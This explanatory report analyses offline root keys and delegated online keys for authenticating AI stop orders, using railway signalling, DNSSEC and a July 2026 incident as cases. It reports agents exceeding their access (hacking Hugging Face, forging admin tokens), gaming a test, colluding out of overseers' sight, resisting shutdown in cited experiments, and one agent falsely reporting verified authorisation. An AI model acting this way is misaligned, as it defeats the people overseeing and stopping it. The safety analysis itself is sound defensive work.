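# Offline root keys and online delegated keys for urgent AI stop orders

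## Why stop orders need keys, and why one key is not enough

An AI stop order is a signed message that tells computers to halt a named AI system, or part of one. The computers that receive it must be able to check that the sender had the right to send it. Senders usually prove this by signing the message with a cryptographic key, which is a secret number. Whoever has the key can stop the system, so much of the design concerns where to keep the key and what happens if someone steals it. In some large key systems, including the one that secures the internet's naming root, operators keep a top key offline and under guard, and use it only to authorise shorter-lived keys that do the daily work online. Whether this arrangement suits stop orders is an open question, because stop orders have to go out fast and a guarded key is slow to use by design.

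Suppose an operator runs an AI model on 1,000 servers and wants to be able to halt it on all of them at once. The simplest arrangement is a program on each server that shuts the model down when it receives the word "halt". This is quick and has few parts that can break, but it also lets anyone who can get a message to the servers halt the model.

### Emergency stops without keys

Polish trains obey an emergency stop signal that needs no key. Their radios trigger the emergency brake when they receive a certain sequence of tones on an analogue channel, a system known as radio-stop. Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) explained that any transmitter in range can stop a train this way, because nothing in the signal depends on who sends it. In late August 2023 people sent it without authority in several regions, in some cases along with the Russian anthem and a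 speech by Vladimir Putin. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reported delays on more than 20 connections in one incident. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend. The network operator, PKP PLK, said that passengers were in no danger.

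Such misuse was not new. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* reports that Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads an association of Polish security officers, objected to the word "cyberattack" because PKP PLK records several hundred such misuses a year and people had long treated them as hooliganism. The problem was also hard to fix. In January 2025 Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the Polish infrastructure ministry, told parliament that PKP PLK would start studying a signal that is harder to imitate that year. The analogue system can be retired only when digital radio replaces it. About 1,600 km of line had the digital system by then, the current project covers about 13,800 km, and the ministry could give no completion date.

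The European Train Control System (ETCS) is digital and uses keys to authenticate ordinary messages, but not emergency stop messages. A train and its control centre share a secret key, and each ordinary message carries a message authentication code, a short string that the sender computes from the message and the key. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. De Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia (2016), in *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols*, modelled the exchange mathematically and used a verification program to search for attacks. They found that an attacker could not insert, reorder or replay ordinary messages (replaying means presenting an old but correctly authenticated message as current). When they ran the same tests on emergency stop messages, which carry no code, all three protections failed. The attack requires an existing session between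 a real train and a real control centre, and they acknowledged that getting data into the radio link may be difficult. They expected serious disruption more than collisions.

The specification confirms the finding. UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS* (2015), written by the manufacturers of the signalling equipment, says that the safety layer "does not provide protection for high priority data", the class of message that carries emergency stops. The clauses that create the exemption give no reason for it. The obvious guess is speed, and *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean et al., 2017) notes that the stop bypasses most of the checks, so the software can pass it to the layer above immediately. UNISIG does give a reason for leaving requests to close a connection unprotected, which is that closing one "impacts only on availability". The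 same reasoning would excuse leaving emergency stops unprotected, since a train is safe when stopped.

*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that railway safety engineering assumes random, independent faults. Halting is the conservative response to such faults, but an attacker can deliberately trigger halts everywhere at once, causing a network-wide denial of service.

De Ruiter and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, which is to put an authentication code on emergency stops too and have the receiver check those messages before other traffic. UNISIG's later *EuroRadio FIS* (2023) lists no message type for high-priority data, and every data message in it carries a code. However, a new specification does not by itself update trains already in service. In *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System*, Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager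 (2026) still found weaknesses from legacy standards in minimal, extended and planned future versions of the system.

In the United States, the weak point is the radio link between the locomotive and a device on the last car that can apply the brakes from the rear. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA on the flaw (CVE-2025-1727), explains that packets on this link rely on a checksum. A checksum catches random radio errors but involves no secret, so an attacker with a software-defined radio can compute a correct one and send brake commands, which can cause a sudden stop or even brake failure. CISA knew of no exploitation and noted that the attack does not work remotely. All versions of the protocol have the flaw. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix because the fault lies in the shared protocol,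 and the railroads' association is pursuing replacement equipment.

The operator with 1,000 servers is better off building the check in before deployment, since adding it later means changing every receiver. Speed is a poor reason to leave it out, because a computer verifies an authentication code or a signature in far less than a second, though getting hold of the key can take hours.

### Signatures and the trust anchor

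The railway's method, in which both ends share a secret, works better between two parties than for a broadcast. If all 1,000 servers hold the same secret, an attacker who breaks into one can command the other 999. The operator could give each server its own secret, but would then have to guard 1,000 secrets and compute 1,000 codes for every order.

A digital signature avoids this. The operator generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. A program computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. Nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from the public key. Each server therefore needs only the public key, and an intruder who copies it can't use it to forge signatures.

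Signature checking works only if the servers have the right public key. The operator installs this key, called the trust anchor, on the servers before any emergency. The verifier is the software or hardware that checks a signature and acts on the result. In the example, each of the 1,000 servers has one.

A valid signature proves who signed an order, but not when. Suppose the operator halts the model on Monday, resumes it on Tuesday with a signed order, and halts it again on Wednesday after finding a second fault. An eavesdropper who recorded Tuesday's order can resend it on Wednesday evening, and its signature will still be valid. To prevent this replay, the operator numbers the orders, and each verifier rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. ETCS uses a timestamp on ordinary messages in the same way. Each verifier has to store its last number so that it survives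 a restart, because otherwise the old order would work again.

### One key, and two bad places to keep it

Suppose the operator has a single private key. It could keep the key offline in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without revealing it, and lock the module in a safe with no network connection. To use the key, the operator holds a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed session in which several people together bring the key into use. Often a quorum rule also requires at least k of the n key holders to act together. Such a key is very hard to steal. But if the model misbehaves at three on a Sunday morning, the holders have to wake up, travel, open the safe and follow the script before the first server gets the order. Even a well-drilled group would probably need hours.

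The other option is to keep the key online, where signing takes a second. But a thief who gets in can sign just as quickly, and the operator cannot then regain control by sending a message, because the servers accept only messages signed with the stolen key. If the operator signs an order to replace that key with a new one, the thief can sign the same order naming a different key, and the servers cannot tell which order to follow. The operator then has to replace the trust anchor on each server by hand. At ten minutes a server, this takes 167 hours, or a week of round-the-clock work for one technician.

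A second level of keys solves this problem. The operator keeps a root key offline and uses it only to certify or cancel other keys, never to sign stop orders. The public half of the root key is the trust anchor. A separate online key stays connected and ready for daily use. The two are linked by a certificate, which is a signed statement about what a public key is for or whom it belongs to. Here the certificate is a delegation, a statement signed with the root key that a given online key may sign certain things until a certain date. The time during which the delegation counts is its validity period. Cancelling it earlier is called revocation and requires a signature from the root key.

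When a stop order arrives with its delegation attached, the verifier works through these checks:

1. The root's signature on the delegation matches the trust anchor.
2. The current time falls inside the validity period, and no revocation names this delegation.
3. The delegation covers this kind of order and this model.
4. The online key's signature matches the order.
5. The order's number is higher than the last one accepted.

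If all five hold, the server halts the model. This can happen within seconds because the slow step, the key ceremony, took place weeks earlier. If someone steals the online key, the operator can revoke the delegation and certify a new key without changing any trust anchors. ETCS uses a similar scheme based on shared secrets. In UNISIG's key hierarchy, transport keys are used to issue and revoke authentication keys, and the train and control centre derive a new session key from an authentication key for each connection.

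### Forged stop, blocked stop, forged resume

A stop system can go wrong in three ways, and any key arrangement needs judging against all of them.

A **forged stop** is a halt that no authorised person ordered, whether the attacker made up the message or replayed an old one. The August 2023 incident in Poland is a clear example. The immediate harm is the loss of whatever the halted system was doing. Forged stops probably also do slower harm, since an operator who suffers a false halt every week will be tempted to disconnect the receiver.

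A **blocked stop** is an authorised halt that fails to take effect on some or all of the servers. An attacker may have jammed the network, but the cause can also be a lost key, an expired delegation, a wrong clock or a key holder who doesn't answer the phone. Signing a stop order doesn't help if the order never arrives. de Ruiter and colleagues found that an attacker could delete even ordinary ETCS messages unnoticed, because each timestamp only has to be later than the one before, so a gap doesn't show that a message is missing. They suggested using a counter that goes up by exactly one with each message. In case all traffic is jammed, the specification lets a railway have trains brake after a set period without messages, but the default settings are an infinite period and no reaction.

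ETCS does have a partial backstop. A train travels on a movement authority, which lets it go as far as a stated point, and it needs a new grant to go further. This does not protect against a danger that appears within the stretch already granted. An AI system would have a similar backstop under a lapsing permission, which lets it run only until a set time unless someone renews it.

A **forged resume** restarts a halted system without authority. Chothia and colleagues note that on the railway, the message that cancels an emergency stop has to pass full authentication, although the stop itself does not. An attacker could therefore halt a train but not release it. This design makes sense where wrongful movement is worse than a wrongful halt. For an AI model, whether a wrongful restart is worse than a wrongful halt depends on what the model does and why the operator halted it.

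Reducing the risk of one of these failures tends to increase the risk of another. Under a k-of-n quorum rule, a thief needs k keys to forge an order, while n − k + 1 absent or unwilling holders are enough to block one. For 3-of-5, both numbers are three. For 5-of-5, a thief needs all five keys, but a single holder on a long flight can block the stop. For 1-of-5, any holder can send the order immediately, but a thief needs only one key to forge it.

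### The exposure window

A two-level system accepts that someone may steal the online key, so it matters how long the theft stays useful. The exposure window is the time from the theft of a key until verifiers no longer accept what it signs. Two processes can end it, and the window is whichever of the two times is shorter:

W = min(V, D + R + S)

V is the validity time left when the key is stolen. D is the time to detect the theft, R the time to revoke the key, and S the time for the revocation to spread to the verifiers. For the 1,000 servers, invented but reasonable figures are 24 hours to detect the theft, 8 hours to hold a key ceremony and sign the revocation, and 1 hour for the revocation to reach every server.

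| Delegation | Theft happens | V | D + R + S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | after 10 days | 480 hours | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| 30 days | after 10 days, never detected | 480 hours | no end | 480 hours |
| 24 hours | after 6 hours | 18 hours | 33 hours | 18 hours |

With long delegations, the operator depends on noticing the theft and on the revocation getting through. An attacker who can block stop orders can perhaps block revocations too, and a server that never receives the revocation will accept the stolen key until the validity period V ends. With short delegations, detection hardly matters. If the theft happens at a random moment, the thief has half the validity period left on average, and a thief who can choose the moment gets nearly all of it. However, short delegations mean more work for the root. A root key that has to be taken out of the safe every morning is barely offline,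 and if a renewal is missed, the operator has no valid online key and a stop order needed at that time would be blocked.

The formula also assumes conditions that real systems fail to meet. V limits the damage only if verifiers check the date each time they act. In ETCS, the UNISIG specification has equipment check a key's validity only before it sets up a connection. A key that expires during a connection does not end it, so the actual window lasts until the session ends. Verifiers also need a trustworthy clock, which the same specification leaves to the equipment manufacturer. Finally, a thief who controls the machine connected to the HSM can keep requesting signatures without copying the key, even under the next delegation, until someone removes their access.

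The validity window limits how long a stolen key works, but does little to limit the harm a thief can do in that time. A thief can send a forged stop order to all 1,000 servers in seconds, and no realistic validity period is short enough to prevent that. The types of order the key is allowed to sign therefore matter as much as the delegation's end date. If the key can sign only stop orders, the thief can keep halting the model until the window closes. A thief whose stolen key can also sign resume orders needs only one minute to restart a model that the operator halted because it was dangerous.

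## How fast an AI stop order must arrive, and who would send it

How quickly a stop order must arrive depends on how quickly the AI system does damage. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that can carry out tasks using tools such as a command line.

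Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a timed list of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 agent transcripts. Other AI agents did most of the reading and made mistakes, so the researchers' counts are approximate.

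### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one tended to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Wijk and colleagues, around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

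The attack began on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38 (all times are UTC) an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. Twenty-six minutes later, working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems were on the agents' message board. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

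At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. The attack continued without them. Agents copied Hugging Face source code early on 13 July, and the last of them lost access only when Hugging Face shut them out. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the final action at 14:14 that day, more than 36 hours after the coordinators stopped. Halting most copies of an AI system, even the most important ones, may therefore leave enough running to carry on.

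It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. These accounts could both be true if software raised an alert on Saturday and people acted on it on Monday. This is a guess, but Hugging Face's listed fixes include alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

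Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents these were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

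OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same test. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, the company took the compromised server offline, then resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

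### Where the time went

The time from the start of harm to a complete halt has five parts:

T = T(detect) + T(decide) + T(sign) + T(deliver) + T(enforce)

Detection lasts until a person notices the problem or a monitoring program flags it. Decision lasts until someone with the authority to halt the system chooses to do so. Signing then produces the stop order, and delivery sends it to the verifiers. Enforcement lasts until no copy of the system is running.

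| Part | What happened at OpenAI | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the first data taken from Hugging Face to the alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Decision, signing and delivery | From the alert to the first halted runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Enforcement | From the first halted runs to the shutdown of the last related model on 29 July | about 10 days |

OpenAI's timeline doesn't separate the decision to stop from the delivery of the order, and it shows no signing step. The responders presumably halted the runs with their ordinary administrative access. The incident therefore provides a direct measurement of the delays around signing, but not of the time signing takes.

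Detection took 97% of the time up to the first halted run, but enforcement took longer than detection if the end point is the shutdown of every related model. The clock could arguably start later, because the alert on 19 July concerned a separate burst of activity against OpenAI's own systems. Much of that day's damage came after the alert, during the five and a half hours it took to stop the activity. By 14:43 agents had read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account for itself on an internal server.

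Slow messages contributed little to the ten days that enforcement took. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six processes started by the agents, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July staff reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Someone then found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which OpenAI shut down on 29 July. A faster stop order would not have reached that checkpoint because nobody had it on the list, but a permission that expired would eventually have halted it without anyone having to find it.

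Decision time is harder to determine from the timeline, because a decision not to stop leaves no interval to measure. The first halt, on 19 July, came 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Those weeks covered several runs, so they should not be counted as a single delay, but no signing system would have shortened them. After the alert, someone investigated and judged that the run could continue.

Giving more people the power to stop does not solve this by itself. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes an accident at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which needs no key or permission. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

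Since then, Hugging Face has added new alerting, and OpenAI says it is writing severity levels that trigger escalation and will decide in advance who may pause or terminate a run. These changes also matter for key design, because if an alert reaches someone with authority within minutes, the hours that a key ceremony takes become the largest part of the total delay.

### What a slow key would have cost

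Suppose OpenAI had noticed the attack at 16:07 on 11 July, when an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, and the person on call had immediately decided to halt the agents. That person could have sent a signed order within about a minute using an online key. If only an offline key had been available, the eight-hour ceremony assumed earlier for the operator with 1,000 servers would have delayed the order until 00:07 on 12 July.

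The agents found credentials for several Hugging Face systems in those eight hours. By 17:58 they had those for its cloud accounts. At 19:32 they found a private key for its code repository, and at 20:18 a key to its corporate network. By 21:06 they had a working login token for its internal messaging platform. Shortly before midnight they read a secret that opened the tool managing access to its server clusters. Each gave the agents another way back in, so a late stop would also have meant a longer clean-up.

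Even an operator who noticed the leak at once would have had only 26 minutes before usable credentials appeared on the message board. If signing, delivery and the first enforcement together took ten minutes, that operator would have had about a quarter of an hour to decide. Ten minutes seems a reasonable target to take from this incident, though one incident is thin evidence and a faster AI system would need a tighter limit. An eight-hour ceremony would be far too slow, and so would a one-hour ceremony, which would need the key holders to live close by and be awake.

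Some of the same evidence counts against keeping a stop key online. On 13 July at 08:46, agents stole a key from one of OpenAI's internal servers. The server used the key to sign login tokens, so the agents could use it to forge an administrator's token. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key among files the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to forge a new administrator token, which the server accepted, so the stolen key had remained usable for at least six days.

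If the operator had kept a stop key as an ordinary file in the store of 956 secrets, the agents could probably have read it. The secrets they took included credentials for the security monitoring tool, so an intruder could plausibly find the keys to the safety system too. An HSM would have stopped the agents from copying the key, but not necessarily from using it. Agents that want to keep running have the most to gain from a forged resume order, which is another reason why a key that can sign stop orders should not be able to sign resume orders.

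### Who could order a stop

Nobody ordered OpenAI to stop its agents. Hugging Face ended the attack from its own side by cutting access and revoking credentials. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to close off a customer's machine that the agents were using. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could not have told a regulator whom to send an order to, so even a government with a perfectly guarded signing key would not have known whom to order to stop.

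The law is just as unsettled. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, but none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

In the United States, no law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but does not specify who may order a halt. State AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose. California came closer with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but by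 early October Congress had enacted no federal system for stopping AI. Perez dislikes the phrase "kill switch" because it implies that stopping an AI is a matter of building a reliable device. He thinks the harder task is deciding who may use it, on what evidence and with what review afterwards.

The US government has nevertheless ordered something close to a stop, using a power meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to the AI developer Anthropic. The directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, but it did not disclose a specific national-security finding, publish the directive or state its legal basis. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had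 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The order targeted foreign users, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any stop order can have the same problem. Even if an order precisely names part of a system, when the verifiers cannot distinguish that part from the rest, the operator has to halt everything or leave some of the target running.

Anthropic disputed the order. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and a technical basis. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The stop had a deadline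 measured in minutes, while the resume took almost three weeks and depended on evidence. This difference is a fair argument for giving stop and resume orders different keys and procedures.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to a safe state. It also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents certain risks. Perez finds that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence is needed or under what conditions the system may resume. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an emergency shutdown of intelligent information services only when an agency requests one.

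Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's AI standard, and reports that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI plans to decide who may terminate a run, which would be a step towards this if the plan covers models in public use as well as tests.

His evidence that this matters comes from a public database of AI incidents. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 cases, using rules he had set beforehand. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Cases of false information and economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority to act, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system. The database probably under-counts successful stops, since a system halted before it does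 harm may never get an entry, so the 80% is better read as a description of recorded failures than as a general rate. The difference between kinds of harm looks more useful. It suggests that a new legal power to stop agents would achieve little unless someone also built the means to carry it out.

Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each place where an agent can be halted, and an emergency public power to order a halt at the infrastructure layer. He also wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Emergency power over infrastructure would have worked better in the July attack than an order to the developer, because Hugging Face knew which machines the agents were coming from a week before anyone knew whose agents they were. But more companies would receive stop orders, and each would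 need a way to tell a genuine order from a forgery.

An order from a government to a company and an order from a company to its servers need different checks. A company's lawyers can read a directive and telephone the department that sent it, but a server has to rely on a signature. In the June case, the Commerce Department made the decision and Anthropic carried it out with its own technical controls. If that division of roles holds, the developer or cloud provider would have the signing key, and a government order would be one of the grounds for using it. A government could instead hold a key that the servers accept directly. This would save the time spent on telephone calls and legal review, but it would remove the last chance for a person to question the order before it took effect. Anyone who stole the key could also halt models at every company whose servers accepted it.

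### Agents that obey the wrong person

Much of the research on shutting down AI systems concerns models that refuse. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which ranks above the user's instructions, made most of them more likely to resist. These scenarios were artificial, and Perez notes that models resisted shutdown only about 16% of the time in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. Even that rate would be far too high for a safety mechanism. A stop order should therefore go to the program that runs the model, which can cut off the model's tools or close its accounts without its agreement.

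The opposite failure also occurs, when an agent obeys a stop command from someone with no authority to give it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes a case, cited by Perez, in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and gave an agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. It had identified him as the owner mainly from his display name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check. Like the false radio signals that halted Polish trains, this was a forged stop, but it also gave the stranger control of the system. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows the danger of accepting a stop command without verifying the sender. Perez concludes that stopping needs reliable authentication as well as a clear allocation of authority.

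The agents in the July attack had the same problem. They used messages such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid damaging one another's work, but anyone on the board could post these under any name. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Early on 13 July, another agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action it had not intended.

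Within about an hour, some agents had begun posting a public key next to their names and signing their later orders with the matching private key. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender had any right to give orders, because nothing verified the first claim to a name. At least one agent considered verifying a signature, appears to have run the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation.

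## The root of the internet's naming system

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A program called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider or a company for its users, queries a root server to find the servers for .com, then queries one of those to find the servers for example.com, and so on. The original DNS gave resolvers no reliable way to detect a forged answer, so the DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) added signatures. Each part of the hierarchy, called a zone, signs its own records, and the zone above it publishes a signed fingerprint of the lower zone's key. A resolver can then follow a chain of signatures down from the root zone, which lists top-level domains such as .com and .org. No zone sits above the root, so every resolver that checks signatures (the verifier) has to store the root's public key (the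 trust anchor) in advance.

The root's operators have signed it since 2010 and publish their rules in detail. Under those rules, a stolen online key would stay useful for weeks or months, which would be far too long for AI stop orders. Most of that time comes from how far ahead the operators sign delegations, a choice that a stop-order operator would also face.

### Who holds the two keys

The root zone uses two kinds of key. The key signing key (KSK) is the offline root key and signs only the key set, a short list of the root's current public keys. The zone signing key (ZSK) is the online key and signs all the other records. A signed key set is a delegation because it lets resolvers accept records signed with the listed ZSK until a certain date.

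ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the KSK through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers, which publishes as IANA. The company Verisign manages the ZSK. Most zones have one operator for both keys, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) points out. Nobody who helps control access to one of the root's keys may have a role in controlling the other.

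IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to be present before anyone can use the key signing key (KSK). The key is kept in a hardware security module (HSM), inside a safe, at each of at least two guarded sites. An administrator and a witness together open the safe room, and two safe controllers open the safes. Three of seven crypto officers, who come from the wider internet community and have no ties to ICANN or Verisign, then unlock deposit boxes that hold their credentials for the HSM.

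IANA puts the chance of a dishonest group being able to do this at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. Under the same assumption, the chance that three or more of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, so much of the protection comes from the other roles. The estimate seems to treat each person's honesty as independent, which would leave out a threat or bribe that reaches several people together. The absence of five officers is also enough to block a ceremony.

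### One quarter, from request to release

IANA and Verisign work in calendar quarters. For the quarter that began on 1 October 2026, IANA's *DNSSEC Information* gave 12 August as the date of the ceremony, the 62nd. That was 50 days ahead, and the rules require at least 33. The work goes as follows:

1. Verisign sends IANA a key signing request, a file that lists the public keys for each part of the quarter and the dates that each signature should cover. Verisign signs the lists with the ZSK to prove that it has the private half.
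2. IANA staff confirm the file's fingerprint with Verisign over a separate channel, such as a phone call. They carry the file to the signing computer on removable media, because that computer has no network connection.
3. At the ceremony, the administrator sets the computer's clock by hand and three officers activate the HSM. It then signs nine key sets, one for each ten-day slot of the quarter.
4. IANA returns the batch to Verisign, which stores it and publishes each key set when its slot begins.
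5. Every day, Verisign's systems sign the rest of the zone with the ZSK and distribute it to the 12 organisations that run the root servers.

Each signature on a key set lasts 21 days and overlaps with the next one by 11 days. The ZSK practice statement from Verisign (2024) gives "at least 15 days" for these signatures, which is consistent with 21. Verisign's signatures on the other records last 13 to 15 days. Resolvers may reuse a cached key set for up to 48 hours. The ZSK changes every quarter, and Verisign lists each one from the last slot before its quarter to the first slot after it, so that resolvers have time to update their cached copies. Each ZSK is therefore listed for about 110 days.

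With a schedule like this, the operator with 1,000 servers would not need a ceremony every morning to issue 24-hour delegations. The people at one ceremony can sign a long series of short delegations and leave someone else to release them one at a time. If IANA instead signed a single key set for the whole quarter, a thief could use any copy of it until the quarter ended. With staggered dates, no published key set has more than 21 days left to run. This benefit depends on keeping the unreleased key sets secret, and IANA classes them as confidential.

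### How long a stolen zone signing key would work

Suppose a thief copies the ZSK on 15 October 2026. This would be difficult because Verisign keeps the key in HSMs, but an intruder who controlled the signing system could do similar harm by having false records signed. With the copied key, the thief can sign a record that lists their own servers as the servers for .com. To fool a resolver, the thief has to deliver this record to it, for example by controlling part of the network between the resolver and the root servers. The thief also has to supply a properly signed key set that lists the stolen ZSK.

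DNSSEC has no message that revokes a ZSK. Verisign can only stop using the key and publish a key set without it. Nothing in an old key set shows that a newer one exists, so the thief can replay the old one until its signature expires. Web certificates have revocation lists, and some software-update systems include proofs that information is current, but a resolver has neither for a ZSK. In the formula W = min(V, D + R + S), the second term has no upper limit when the thief can replay old key sets, so the exposure window is V, the time left on the last signed key set that the thief can get.

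The timeline below adds two hypothetical events to the published schedule, a ZSK theft and an emergency ceremony two days later. Neither operator publishes a deadline for replacing a stolen ZSK, but two days is a reasonable guess because IANA plans to be able to sign again within 48 hours of a disaster.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2026 | The ceremony signs nine key sets for the fourth quarter |
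| 19 September | The fourth-quarter ZSK first appears in a published key set |
| 1 October | Verisign starts signing the zone with it |
| 11 October | Verisign releases a key set valid until 1 November |
| 15 October | A thief copies the ZSK (invented) |
| 17 October | An emergency ceremony signs key sets with a new ZSK (invented) |
| 1 November | The key set released on 11 October expires |
| 12 November | Next regular ceremony, for the first quarter of 2027 |
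| 10 January 2027 | The last key set signed in August expires |
| 22 January 2027 | The first key set of the new quarter expires, the last that would normally list the old ZSK |

IANA has scheduled the regular ceremony for November. The expiry dates assume that each signature starts on the first day of its slot, as the practice statement's diagram indicates. The length of the window then depends on what else the thief took and whether anyone noticed.

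| What the thief has | Response | Stolen key works until | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSK and published key sets | Emergency ceremony on 17 October | 1 November | 17 days |
| ZSK and the unreleased key sets | Emergency ceremony on 17 October | 10 January | 87 days |
| ZSK and published key sets | None, because nobody notices | 22 January | 99 days |

Signing ahead accounts for the 70-day difference between 17 and 87 days. The key sets for November and December were not yet needed on 15 October, and the thief could not have taken them if IANA had signed each one only when it was due. Verisign stores the unreleased key sets and also runs the ZSK, so one intrusion could plausibly reach both. A thief who took the new ZSK and its key sets on the day of the August ceremony would have had to wait until each set became valid, but could have used the last one until 10 January, 151 days after the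 theft.

An emergency ceremony shortens the window considerably when the thief has only the published key sets. If it took place at any time before 21 October, the stolen ZSK would still last until 1 November, because Verisign had already published a key set with that date. If it took place a little later, Verisign would have released the next key set too, and the stolen ZSK would last until 11 November. The ceremony could also keep the stolen ZSK out of the key sets for the new year, but it could not cancel the signatures made in August. To do that, IANA would have to revoke the KSK that made them, and the root would then need another KSK that resolvers already accepted.

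A sudden change of ZSK can also cause failures. For up to 48 hours, some resolvers would hold an old key set that did not list the new ZSK, and would reject records signed only with that key. Verisign could avoid this by signing every record with both keys for two days. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes this method for ordinary key changes and warns that the extra signatures make answers larger.

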